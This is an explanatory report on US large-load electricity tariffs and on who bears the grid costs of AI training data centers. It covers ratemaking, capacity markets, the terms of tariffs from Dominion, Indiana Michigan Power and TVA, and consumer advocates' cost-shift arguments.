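# Large-load electricity tariffs and who pays the grid cost of AI training

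## How electricity costs are divided among customers

A large-load electricity tariff is a published rate, with contract terms attached, that a utility applies to every customer above a set size, often somewhere between 25 and 100 megawatts (MW). Most American tariffs of this kind are recent, and data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind online services and artificial intelligence (AI), are the main reason for them. Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Headlines*, cite a count of 25 utilities in 19 states with approved tariffs specific to data centers, 18 of them from 2024 and 2025. (The data center company CloudHQ paid for that study and reviewed it before publication.)

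The dispute behind the tariffs is about who pays for the grid. The power needed to train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) has roughly doubled every year (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026). A single data center campus can now need a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025, PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington DC, forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of those gigawatts (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026).

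New demand on this scale requires new power plants, lines and substations. Whether households pay for some of them depends on the ordinary rules of utility ratemaking, which long predate AI.

### What a utility may collect

Most Americans get their electricity from an investor-owned company with a local monopoly over the wires. In return for the monopoly, a state commission decides how much the company may collect. The yearly total is the revenue requirement, and Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, set it out as a sum:

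revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base) + taxes

Operating expenses include wages, repairs, fuel and purchased power. The rate base is the money investors have put into plants, lines and other equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid back. The allowed rate of return combines the interest on the utility's debt with a profit for its shareholders. Utilities earn their profit on the rate base, so a utility that builds more earns more, as long as the commission accepts the spending as prudent. They generally earn no profit on fuel.

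Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant that will last 40 years, and the commission allows a return of 7 percent. In the first year, customers owe $25 million in depreciation and $70 million in return, plus fuel, upkeep and taxes. After 20 years, the annual depreciation is still $25 million, but the return has fallen to $35 million because customers have repaid half of the investment. If the utility built the plant for one customer who leaves after ten years, $750 million of the investment is still in the rate base. The plant is then a stranded asset, and the commission has to decide whether the remaining customers or the shareholders pay for what is left.

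### From the total to a bill

The commission next divides the revenue requirement among customer classes, such as residential, commercial, industrial and agricultural. It does this in a rate case, a trial-like proceeding in which the utility, the commission's staff, consumer advocates and large customers present evidence and question each other's witnesses. The guiding principle, called cost causation, is that the customers whose demand causes a cost should pay it.

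The utility sorts its costs into categories and chooses a measure for dividing each one. It might divide metering and billing costs by number of customers, fuel costs by energy use, and the costs of power plants and high-voltage lines by demand at the system's busiest hour. The division also depends on the voltage at which a customer connects. A very large data center usually connects directly to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry bulk power over long distances, and does not use the poles and transformers on a residential street. Xie and colleagues therefore locate the main risk of a cost shift (a cost that one group causes and another pays) in transmission and generation, which utilities have traditionally pooled across all classes. The traditional method does not separate old and new equipment within a class, so an expensive new line goes into the same pool as a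 cheap one from the 1970s.

Rate design then turns each class's share into prices. A typical bill for a large customer has this form:

bill = fixed charge + (energy charge × kilowatt-hours) + (demand charge × kilowatts)

A kilowatt measures how fast a customer draws power, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy used by drawing one kilowatt for an hour. The energy charge, billed per kilowatt-hour, mostly recovers costs that rise with use, such as fuel. The demand charge, billed per kilowatt, recovers the cost of equipment that has to be big enough for the customer's highest draw, even if that draw lasts only an hour a month. Residential bills consist mostly of energy charges.

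How the two charges add up for a customer depends on its load factor, which is its average power use divided by its peak power use over a period. Bertolacini and colleagues put load factors at 80 to 90 percent for data centers and 30 to 40 percent for homes. In their example, two groups of customers both peak at 10 MW, but one averages 3 MW and the other 9 MW. Both groups need the same grid capacity. If a commission divides the cost of shared equipment by peak demand, each group pays half. If it divides the cost by energy use, the group averaging 9 MW pays three quarters. The choice of method can therefore greatly change what each group pays, and customers with a high load factor have an obvious reason to prefer peak demand.

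Transmission charges in PJM show how a peak-based price works. In Atlantic City Electric's *Attachment 1 (Derivation of ACE NITS Charge)* (2026), the utility sets a transmission revenue requirement of $231.7 million against a peak of 2,709 MW. PJM (2026) lists the resulting rate as $85,511 per megawatt per year. A customer with a load factor of 30 percent spreads that charge over few hours of use and pays about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 90 percent the figure is about 1.1 cents. A data center can thus pay a much lower price per kilowatt-hour than a home without anyone subsidizing it. (The rate itself varies a lot by place: PJM lists about $28,500 in one FirstEnergy zone and $138,800 in American Electric Power's.)

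Using the same figures, if a data center added 1,000 MW to Atlantic City Electric's peak and needed no new lines, it would take on 27 percent of the bill, about $62 million a year, and existing customers would pay that much less. If the utility had to build lines for the data center and pooled their cost, existing customers would pay 73 cents of every added dollar. They would pay more than they did before the data center arrived if the new lines cost more than about $86 million a year.

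Peak-based charges also reward customers for using less electricity during peaks. Texas assigns wholesale transmission costs by the four coincident peak (4CP) method, which bases each distribution utility's share on its demand at the moment of the system's peak in each of four summer months. Large customers whose own charges follow the same formula can try to predict those moments and switch off briefly, so that they pay little for transmission lines they use the rest of the year. A draft report at the state's utility commission recommended counting more peaks and measuring each over a longer interval, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*.

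### Who owns the power plants

Everything so far applies to wires throughout the country. How generation costs are divided varies by state, because utilities own the power plants in some states but not in others.

Where one company owns both the power plants and the grid, as in most of the Southeast, a plant built for a data center enters the rate base like any other. For example, Entergy Louisiana will serve Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, planned at 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, with three new gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 gigawatts and up to 1.5 gigawatts of solar. Xie and colleagues report that Meta has agreed by contract to cover the revenue requirement of those plants. Without such an agreement, all customers would share the plants' cost, and would continue to do so if the campus turned out smaller than planned.

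Other states restructured their electricity industries, mostly around 2000. Independent companies own the power plants there and sell into a wholesale market run by a grid operator, while the utility still owns the wires. A large customer can often sign its own contract with a plant owner. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus that Crusoe is developing for OpenAI in Abilene is in the area run by ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. The campus combines a grid connection with behind-the-meter power, which is generated on the customer's own site and does not pass through the utility's meter. Its permits allow roughly 360 MW of gas turbines. The two models overlap in places. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, owns power plants and charges regulated rates, but it also buys and sells in PJM's markets.

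In a restructured market, no single company is responsible for building enough plants to meet peak demand. PJM therefore runs a capacity market, an auction that pays generators to be available in a future year. Suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. PJM forecasts peak demand and calculates how much capacity would limit shortages to about one day in ten years. It uses the result to draw a downward-sloping demand curve, so it buys less capacity when the price is higher. Generators offer their capacity, and the point where the offers meet the curve sets the price for all of them.

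Because of that common price, a new data center can raise other customers' bills even when it pays its own in full. In a hypothetical market, customers need 100,000 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, so they pay $10 million a day. If a new data center adds 1,000 MW and the price rises to $110, it pays $110,000 a day for its own share, and the existing customers' total rises to $11 million. The extra $1 million goes to generators. In principle, it attracts new plants that bring the price down again, but that takes years. The effect is largest when supply is tight, because a small increase in demand then raises the auction price sharply. PJM buys capacity in advance based on a forecast, so an overestimate of data center growth can raise the price before the data centers are built, even if they never are.

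ERCOT has no capacity market, so Texas customers do not pay for forecast demand through a forward auction. Generators there earn money mainly by selling energy, at prices that rise steeply when reserves run short.

### What states and the federal government control

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power). States regulate retail sales, local distribution, power plants, and the siting and construction of projects such as data centers. In its June 2026 order on PJM, FERC confirmed that states will continue to regulate the terms of retail sales to large loads and decide who may make them. It also noted that wholesale sales inside ERCOT are outside its jurisdiction because they do not count as interstate commerce.

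A data center on a high-voltage line is still legally a retail customer, so large-load tariffs are mostly a matter for state commissions. But some of the costs that states divide among customers are federally regulated transmission costs. FERC approves what a transmission owner may collect, usually through a formula that the owner updates every year. Local transmission costs are then divided among users in proportion to their load, while the costs of regional lines are divided by more complicated methods, as Grid Strategies' *Federal Transmission Pricing Vol. 1* (2026) describes. The state commission splits the resulting charge among customer classes. A decision by either regulator can therefore shift costs from some customers to others, and preventing such a shift requires action by both.

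A new power plant typically pays directly for the grid upgrades its connection requires, whereas the cost of upgrades for a new large customer has usually been included in general transmission rates.

FERC has begun to test the boundary between federal and state authority over large loads. On 18 June 2026 it ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for large loads, and it listed preventing cost shifting among the subjects to address. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for these loads, because the studies determine which upgrades go into transmission rates. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, partly because it found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection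 plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new loads and new generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### What a training site looks like to the grid

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), process an enormous body of data together. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machines in a large training run draw on average 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum power, and that a run can last for months. The draw is flat from hour to hour and day to day. Power use for inference, which means using the finished model to answer users, follows people's habits more closely and varies over the day.

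One model of a training site uses an eight-GPU machine that averages 7.3 kilowatts and peaks at 8.5, a load factor of 86 percent. That is in the middle of the range that Bertolacini and colleagues give for data centers. This is useful support for their range, which comes from a study with an industry sponsor. But the 86 percent describes a machine in the middle of a run. A site that is still installing equipment or is between runs will have a lower load factor over a year. With cooling and a safety margin, a site with 100,000 of these GPUs needs about 131 MW of supply.

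Over seconds, a training cluster's power use drops sharply and recovers repeatedly, because its GPUs calculate in lockstep and then stop to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the load of a large cluster falls by 80 to 95 percent within fractions of a second, and that this repeats every few seconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports a slightly smaller drop for a whole facility, to 20 to 25 percent of full power, perhaps because some of the building's equipment keeps running. The length of the cycle depends on the job. Xie and colleagues measured cycles of 10 to 13 seconds on single machines. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), Dominion's instruments recorded a swing about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 cycles per second) over a full year, and engineers at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. An ordinary cloud data center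 runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its total load changes over minutes or hours.

Rapid swings in an AI training site's power use barely affect its usual bill, because demand meters commonly average power over 15 minutes or more and the swings repeat every few seconds. By the measures used to set rates, the site is close to an ideal customer because its measured demand is large and steady. However, the batteries and filters that smooth the swings cost money, and if the site does not install them, someone else may have to.

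### When a newcomer lowers other customers' rates

A short calculation shows how one large customer affects the others. A hypothetical utility sells 10 terawatt-hours (10 billion kilowatt-hours) a year and has a revenue requirement of $1,000 million, so its average rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then buys 5 terawatt-hours a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, paying $400 million a year.

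| Cost of serving the newcomer | Added cost | New revenue requirement | Left for other customers | Their rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents/kWh | $350 million | $1,350 million | $950 million | 9.5 cents |
| 13 cents/kWh | $650 million | $1,650 million | $1,250 million | 12.5 cents |

The two rows differ only in the cost of serving the newcomer, which uses the same energy and pays the same price in both. The low cost is plausible where the utility has spare capacity in its plants and lines, because the newcomer then adds mostly fuel costs and helps pay for existing equipment. The high cost is plausible where the utility has to build, because new equipment now costs much more than utilities paid for the old. In general, to get the change in other customers' rate, the newcomer's price per kilowatt-hour is subtracted from its cost per kilowatt-hour, and the result is multiplied by the ratio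 of its electricity use to theirs. Other customers therefore gain only if the newcomer pays more than the cost it adds.

Neither the data center's lower rate nor the average rate across all customers shows whether the data center raises older customers' rates. Suppose the older customers use 10 terawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the data center uses 5 terawatt-hours at 8 cents but costs 9 cents to serve. The revenue requirement rises from $1,000 million to $1,450 million, and the average rate falls from 10 cents to about 9.7. But the data center pays only $400 million, so the older customers must cover $1,050 million, and their rate rises to 10.5 cents. A state's average electricity price can therefore fall while its households pay more.

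The calculation also covers only one year, while the equipment lasts for decades. In the favorable case, with a cost of 7 cents, if $200 million of the $350 million is depreciation and return on new plant, that $200 million must still be covered after the data center closes and stops making its $400 million in payments. The other customers' rate would then rise to 12 cents, well above its level before the data center came, unless the utility finds another buyer for the capacity or a contract keeps the departed customer paying, for instance through a minimum demand charge that is due whether or not it uses the power.

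## What large-load tariffs require of a data center

A utility can secure payment from a departing data center through a published tariff or a special contract. Under a tariff, each data center signs an electric service agreement that sets the details for its site. The main detail is contract demand, the power that the customer reserves and the utility must be ready to supply. A special contract sets a price and terms for a single customer, which are often confidential.

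Special contracts are older than the current tariffs. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission approved one for Facebook in 2016, according to its *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026). They can also be strict. TeraWulf, a data center company, says its agreement with the Kentucky utility Big Rivers requires it to pay for all the energy and capacity it needs from the regional market, all transmission upgrades, more than $10 million a year for transmission service, and surcharges that begin at more than $16 million a year. TeraWulf expects its payments to greatly exceed the cost of serving it, though it has an interest in that conclusion. The advantage of a tariff over a special contract is that its terms are public and the same for everyone, as the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* points out.

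A signed service agreement can also affect other customers' rates before a data center opens. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), which set Dominion's rates for 2026 and 2027, included only part of the data center spending that Dominion had forecast. It accepted a narrower forecast based on signed service agreements and on signed or pending authorizations for construction.

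### How common the terms are

The Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry nonprofit, and a center at North Carolina State University maintain a public database of these tariffs called DELTa. In November 2025 it held 65 tariffs and service rules from 33 states, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026). By the end of March 2026 it held 77 from 36 states, and the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026) classes 51 of them as approved and 26 as proposed. By the end of June the Smart Electric Power Alliance counted 104, from 37 states. That is 27 more entries in three months but only one more state, so most of the recent growth has come from states that already had such a tariff. (These totals are higher than the 25 utilities that Bertolacini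 and colleagues cite because DELTa also includes proposals, service rules and tariffs open to other large customers.)

Utility Dive reports that state regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, about twice as many as from 2018 through 2024 combined. Experts told the publication that it is too soon to know whether the tariffs work as intended. A 12-year contract signed in 2025 runs until 2037.

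Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, produced the most detailed survey of the terms. They examined 55 tariffs and similar frameworks and identified 18 design elements. According to Utility Dive (2026), eight elements are "established", meaning more than two thirds of the tariffs have had them since before the previous survey in January 2025. Five are "emerging", meaning less common but spreading. Four are stable, and one is in decline.

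The main terms of large-load tariffs tie the growth a utility assumes to the investments it makes, according to E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026). CoBank's *The state of large load rate design* finds that recent filings follow a recognizable template. But tariffs with the same kinds of terms can protect other customers to very different degrees, because the numbers in those terms differ.

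### Getting connected

Every tariff in the Berkeley Lab and Brattle survey has a size threshold, ranging from 0.3 MW to 150 MW, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Half of the entries in DELTa set the threshold at 50 MW or more. The threshold limits the special terms to customers whose departure would leave others with a noticeable cost. It also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, for example by dividing a 60 MW campus into three 20 MW accounts. Some tariffs therefore add up a customer's demand across sites. A model tariff from the staff of Pennsylvania's regulator would apply at 50 MW for an individual customer or 100 MW in aggregate.

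Fewer tariffs now specify the type of customer they cover, the only element the survey found in decline. The researchers connect this element with legislation and the need to avoid discriminatory rates. A minimum load factor can single out data centers without naming them, since most other customers draw power less steadily.

Before a utility agrees to supply several hundred megawatts, its engineers have to study which lines and substations would overload and what it would cost to reinforce them. If the project never goes ahead, other customers may end up paying for the study. More utilities now charge developers a study fee in advance, in some cases as a nonrefundable deposit. The fee may also discourage developers from asking several utilities for power for the same project, a practice that inflates demand forecasts. But it is a weak deterrent because a study costs very little compared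 with a gigawatt campus.

Most tariffs also charge the customer directly for some construction. The customer might pay for its own substation and the line that connects it, often before work starts. Utilities call this payment a contribution in aid of construction. Equipment the customer has paid for stays out of the rate base, so the utility earns no return on it and other customers owe nothing for it if the data center closes. This is the simplest of the tariff's protections, but it covers only equipment that the utility can trace to one customer. The other terms exist mainly to recover the cost of equipment that serves many customers, such as a new power plant or a reinforced regional line.

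### Paying for reserved capacity

The minimum contract length sets how long a customer must keep paying. The median minimum is 12 years in tariffs that utilities have proposed since 2025 and five years in earlier ones. Entergy Louisiana's rate for large, steady customers requires five years, while El Paso Electric has proposed 20. Because Entergy Louisiana's minimum is five years, how well its other customers are protected from the costs of a project like Meta's Hyperion campus depends heavily on the individual contract.

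Even 12 years is short compared with the life of the equipment. The $1 billion plant in the earlier example, which customers pay off over 40 years, would still have $700 million in the rate base when a 12-year contract ended. The utility is relying on the customer to renew or on someone else to need the power. One way to avoid this is to match the contract to the plant's life. *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)* (Lindemann, 2026) reports that under NV Energy's Clean Transition Tariff in Nevada, a large customer can pay for a new clean power plant through an agreement tied to the plant's useful life. The customer owes a fee if it terminates early.

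A ramp schedule sets how fast a data center's contracted demand must grow in its first years, while the campus is still filling up with computers. The utility has to build for the full load, but a customer that paid only for its current use would contribute little at first. A bill that failed in Maryland would have set the minimum at 50 percent of full capacity in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent. Most ramps in recent tariffs last three to five years.

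Whether the ramp counts toward the contract term can change the length of a customer's commitment by several years. Dominion's 14-year term includes a ramp of up to four years, which leaves as few as ten years at full size. Ameren Missouri requires 12 years plus an optional ramp of up to five, so a customer that uses the whole ramp is committed for 17 years, three more than under Dominion's tariff.

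The minimum demand charge addresses the risk that a data center uses less power than it reserved. The utility bills the customer for whichever is larger:

billed demand = the larger of (actual peak demand) and (minimum share × contract demand)

The minimum share is 80 percent in Pennsylvania's model tariff and was 90 percent in the Maryland bill. A training site still owes the minimum if it stands idle between runs or installs gas turbines and buys less from the grid, so developers have a reason to reserve only the capacity they expect to use. Tariffs apply the minimum to the cost of capacity, not fuel. Some make exceptions for customers who agree to have their power interrupted, and the Pennsylvania model would lower the minimum for these customers.

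Two less common tariff terms deal with prices that turn out to be too low. A hold-harmless provision, which the survey classes as emerging, makes the customer cover any gap between what it has paid and what it cost to serve. A price premium, which the survey classes as stable, ensures that the customer pays at least the cost of service, and sometimes adds a payment that lowers other customers' rates. Both require someone to calculate the cost of serving one customer on a shared grid, so both are subject to disputes over cost allocation.

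### Leaving or shrinking

An exit fee is due when a customer ends the contract early. Without one, the customer could close the site and stop paying, whatever the contract length. The simplest formula charges all the minimum payments left in the term, while other tariffs charge a fixed number of years' worth. The Maryland bill would have charged ten years of minimum payments to a customer leaving after year 10. In the survey, exit fees are still emerging, while minimum contract lengths are established.

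The utility can collect the fee only if the customer can pay it. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may own little apart from the site. To cover this risk, the customer provides collateral, which can be cash, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a guarantee from a wealthier parent company. The utility can draw on it after a default. AEP Ohio also has a financial sponsor co-sign the agreement. Utilities commonly ask for less collateral from customers with strong credit, which makes the data center cheaper to finance but leaves other customers dependent on that credit staying strong for a decade or more.

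Many tariffs let a customer reduce its contract demand, and Dominion, Indiana Michigan Power and Ameren Missouri all allow a reduction of up to 20 percent. Some tariffs also let the customer transfer capacity to another customer, which takes over the payments. This helps both customers when the grid is short of capacity, because the new customer gets power sooner and the original one stops paying for megawatts it does not need. If the customer instead reduces its demand without a fee, the utility has already built for the full amount and has to find another buyer itself.

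### Dominion's GS-5

Virginia has one of the most complete large-load tariffs. Dominion proposed GS-5, a new rate class for its largest customers, as part of a general rate case. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition, the state's consumer advocate and several environmental groups took part. After a nine-day hearing in September 2025, the commission approved the class on 25 November 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The last column below applies its terms to a hypothetical 500 MW campus.

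| Term | GS-5 rule | 500 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 25 MW on one contiguous site, with a load factor of at least 75% | Covered if its load factor is high enough |
| Contract length | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 years | At least 10 years at full size |
| Ramp | At least 20% a year | At least 100 MW a year |
| Minimum charge for wires | 85% of contract demand | 425 MW |
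| Minimum charge for generation | 60% of contract demand | 300 MW |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for strong credit | $225 million to $750 million |
| Exit fee | All minimum charges left in the term | Nine years of minimums if it leaves after year 5 |
| Capacity reduction | 20% free, plus 30% if another customer takes it, each with 36 months' notice | 100 MW free, plus 150 MW |

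The minimum is lower for generation than for wires. A plausible reason is that Dominion can use a power plant to serve other customers or sell its output in PJM's market, while a substation beside an empty campus has no other use. The generation minimum also excludes the cost of capacity that Dominion buys through PJM.

Virginia allows some large customers to buy their electricity from a competing supplier. The commission ruled that new customers who do so must also pay Dominion's generation minimum. It reasoned that Dominion must plan years ahead and build enough plants to serve these customers in case they return. A data center that buys elsewhere may therefore pay for part of its generation twice, but without this rule, customers could easily avoid the minimum by choosing another supplier.

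GS-5 has substantial exemptions. Customers who were taking service from Dominion before 2016 owe no minimum demand charges. Customers who were buying from a competing supplier or taking interruptible service at the start of 2025 do not owe the generation minimum. The 14-year term and the collateral apply only to customers who first take service and sign an agreement in 2027 or later. Existing customers may also lower their contract demand once without penalty before the new rules take effect. GS-5 therefore protects other customers mainly against the risks from future data centers in Virginia, and much less against the departure of existing ones.

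The commission rejected a request to calculate minimums from a rolling 12-month average, though it agreed to exempt necessary and planned maintenance. It did not decide what happens to the money from exit fees, but Dominion must report any fees it receives and propose how to treat them in future rate cases.

A customer that stays beyond year 14 still owes minimum charges but can leave without paying an exit fee, which applies only during the original term. At year 14, about 65 percent of the investment in a plant with a 40-year life would still be unpaid.

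### Indiana Michigan Power's tariff

Regulators approved the large-load terms that Indiana Michigan Power added to its existing Industrial Power tariff. Lindemann lists the main provisions. The terms apply to customers above 150 MW, six times Dominion's threshold. They would not apply to a 100 MW data center in Indiana, whereas the same data center in Virginia would face all the GS-5 terms if its load factor was high enough.

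The customer pays for planning studies and provides financial assurance that depends on its credit rating. Its contract includes a five-year load ramp, one year longer than Dominion allows. The customer can reduce its contracted capacity by up to 20 percent. Exit fees apply after year 5, and the customer must give early notice.

The longer ramp suits a training campus that opens building by building, but it could leave the utility with more unused capacity in the early years. The higher threshold also leaves mid-sized data centers on ordinary industrial terms. Ten 100 MW sites would add as much load as a single gigawatt campus, though they are less likely to shut down at the same time unless the same company owns them or the whole industry shrinks.

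The same proceeding produced two additions that have little to do with stranded equipment. The utility will develop a tariff for customers who want to pay for clean power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google will fund a five-year home weatherization program at $500,000 a year. Pennsylvania's model tariff similarly includes an annual contribution to a hardship fund. Such payments help some households directly but are tiny compared with the cost of a power plant.

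### TVA's data center rate

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that supplies power to about 10 million people in seven states. Its board sets its rates, so no state commission holds a hearing on them. On 20 August 2026, the board created a separate rate for data centers. TVA (2026) presented the rate as a way to stop homes and manufacturers from subsidizing data centers.

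TVA's data center rate took effect on 1 October for new and existing data centers, with a phase-in over three fiscal years. 256 Today's *TVA board approves higher power rates for data centers* reports that the rate moves data centers out of the manufacturing class and into four categories based on contract demand. TVA expects their bills to rise by about 10 percent on average. New or expanding data centers above 5 MW also owe a capacity commitment charge of about $1.5 million per megawatt, payable over three to five years.

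TVA's charge is the same amount per megawatt as Dominion's collateral, but TVA collects it as a payment, while Dominion holds the collateral as security and releases it over the contract term if the customer pays its bills. A 500 MW campus would pay TVA $750 million, or $150 million to $250 million a year. Collecting so much early reduces the amount at risk if the customer later leaves.

The other protections are harder to assess. In *TVA's data center rate talk is cheap until it isn't* (2026), the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy complains that the board voted based on one slide with seven bullet points, and that TVA disclosed neither a contract minimum nor an exit fee. The group campaigns against much of TVA's power plant policy, but local journalism supports its complaint about disclosure. In *Will utility bills rise from data centers?*, Eggers (2026) also found that TVA did not publish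 the calculations behind its promise to protect other customers.

In November, DiGangi (2026) reported in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* that TVA had used the new terms for a deal worth $1.7 billion. The capacity commitment charge alone would reach that sum at roughly 1,130 MW, although the total may include other payments. Whether other customers are protected depends on how much TVA has to build for the data center and how much of the money arrives before the data center could leave, so a large total alone does not show that they are.

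### What an exit can leave unpaid

An illustrative example shows how the terms work together. A utility spends $1.2 billion on equipment for a 500 MW training campus and recovers the investment evenly over 30 years, at $40 million a year. The campus pays a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt per month, with a minimum of 80 percent of contract demand. It therefore owes at least:

400,000 kilowatts × $20 × 12 months = $96 million a year

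The campus owes a minimum of $96 million a year even if it draws only 200 MW, for which it would otherwise pay $48 million. The minimum is less than the $120 million it would pay at full demand. If the utility earns a 7 percent return on the unrecovered investment, as in the earlier example, the equipment costs customers $592 million in its first five years. Minimum payments over that period total $480 million, so other customers could have to cover the remaining $112 million even if the campus meets all its obligations.

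Suppose the campus closes after year 5. Ordinary rates have recovered $200 million of the investment, so $1 billion remains. If the exit fee is three years of minimum charges, the campus pays $288 million and leaves $712 million unrecovered.

That figure assumes the campus pays the whole fee at once and the utility uses all of it to pay down the investment. If the campus instead pays over three years and the utility puts the money toward the yearly cost of the equipment, the fee falls about $34 million short of that cost, and $880 million of the investment remains at the end of year 8.

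The outcome is much better under GS-5's formula. The fee covers the rest of a 14-year term, so the campus would owe nine years of minimum charges, or $864 million. But if the campus went bankrupt, Dominion might recover only the collateral it holds. It releases one fourteenth each year, so after five years it would hold at most $482 million, or $145 million if the customer had qualified for the full credit reduction.

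| What the customer pays on leaving after year 5 | Payment | Investment left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Three years of minimum charges | $288 million | $712 million |
| Minimum charges for the rest of a 14-year term | $864 million | $136 million |
| Full GS-5 collateral only | $482 million | $518 million |
| GS-5 collateral after a 70% reduction only | $145 million | $855 million |

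The commission decides who pays the remainder. According to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, regulators typically let the utility record a stranded cost as a regulatory asset, an amount it may collect through future rates, sometimes after a review of whether the spending was prudent. The remaining customers are therefore likely to pay unless the commission finds fault with the utility's decision to build. If the utility recovers $712 million over the remaining 25 years with a 7 percent return, those customers would owe about $78 million in the first year, or about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour if they buy 10 terawatt-hours a year.

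Regulators can soften the effect. With securitization, the utility sells bonds at a lower interest rate than its usual return, and customers repay them through their bills. This reduces the cost, but the same customers still pay it. A commission can also shorten the period over which the utility recovers its investment. The utility in the example would have recovered $400 million by year 5 if the period were 15 years instead of 30, but charges would have been higher in the meantime. This protects other customers well if the data center pays those charges, but if they go into general rates, other customers only pay sooner.

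Finding a new user for the capacity would help the most. Another data center that took all 500 MW at the same price would pay $120 million a year, more than enough to cover the $78 million. The utility would then have collected both an exit fee and a new customer's payments for the same equipment. This is why Virginia's exit fee takes reassigned capacity into account, and why it matters who receives the money. If the new data center took only 250 MW, it would pay $60 million, and other customers would owe the remaining $18 million in the first year.

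How easily the utility can resell the capacity depends on what it built and why the data center left. A power plant is easier to reuse than a substation. If a single company failed during a power shortage, several others would probably be eager to take its place. But the New Mexico survey quotes a warning from the energy research group RMI that data centers could abandon their contracts if their business models fail or if better hardware and software reduce the power they need. Those causes would affect many data centers at once, so utilities could need new customers when few companies wanted more capacity.

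## The case that other customers pay for AI's grid

Consumer advocates argue that households can end up paying for data centers even if no data center breaks a contract. The fullest statement of this view is *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), from the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School. Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates and came away skeptical of utilities' assurances that data centers cover their own costs. In Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*, Peskoe, who directs the initiative, said, "We're all paying for the energy costs of the world's wealthiest corporations."

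The argument is mostly that utilities have the motive and opportunity to shift costs to other customers. A utility profits from building infrastructure, and it prepares most of the evidence that a commission uses to decide who pays. Martin and Peskoe did not measure how much data centers had added to household bills, and they wrote in March 2025, before regulators had approved many of today's large-load tariffs.

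### Discounts in confidential contracts

If the price in a special contract is below the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from other customers in its next rate case. That cost is hard to establish. Experts disagree about whether to use the average cost of the whole system or the cost of the newest equipment, and about how many years to consider. The commission divides costs among large classes of customers in a rate case, but in a special contract case the utility claims to know the cost of serving one customer, and few others have the data to check.

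Martin and Peskoe looked at 40 special contract cases and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Commissions usually let the utility keep the terms confidential. Consumer groups rarely take part because a single contract affects consumers' rates only indirectly. Some state laws do not require the price to cover the cost. Kansas allows its commission to approve a special rate to promote jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has removed its commission's power to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

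The best evidence that a utility would act on this incentive comes from an antitrust suit against Duke Energy. Duke gave a large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a cheaper supplier. Internal documents, which became public only because that supplier sued, described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. But Duke was competing to supply small nonprofit utilities, not data centers, so the case is evidence of how utilities behave but not of a subsidy to AI.

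Utilities reply that their contracts recover the full cost of service. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could overpay, although they doubt that a utility could attract one that way. A commission can set rules for special contracts. Kentucky's commission allows a discount only when the utility has spare generating capacity, and the discount can last at most five years and no more than half the length of the contract. The price must also exceed the marginal cost of serving the customer. The commission used these rules to reject a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it did not believe the utility's forecast of market prices.

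A published tariff prevents most cost shifting of this kind, because other customers can challenge its price whenever the utility asks for new rates. They can still lose the dispute over how much it costs to serve large-load customers, and the tariff is of little use if the utility can still negotiate separate deals with those customers.

### Lines built for a few sites

In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing power plant retirements and data center growth, mainly in Virginia. It allocated half of the cost according to each utility's share of regional demand and the other half using a computer model of who would benefit. Virginia's utilities received about half of the bill and Maryland's about a tenth. Maryland's state formulas assign an average of 66 percent of transmission costs to residential customers, so households there would cover roughly $330 million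 of the construction cost, partly for lines that serve data centers in another state.

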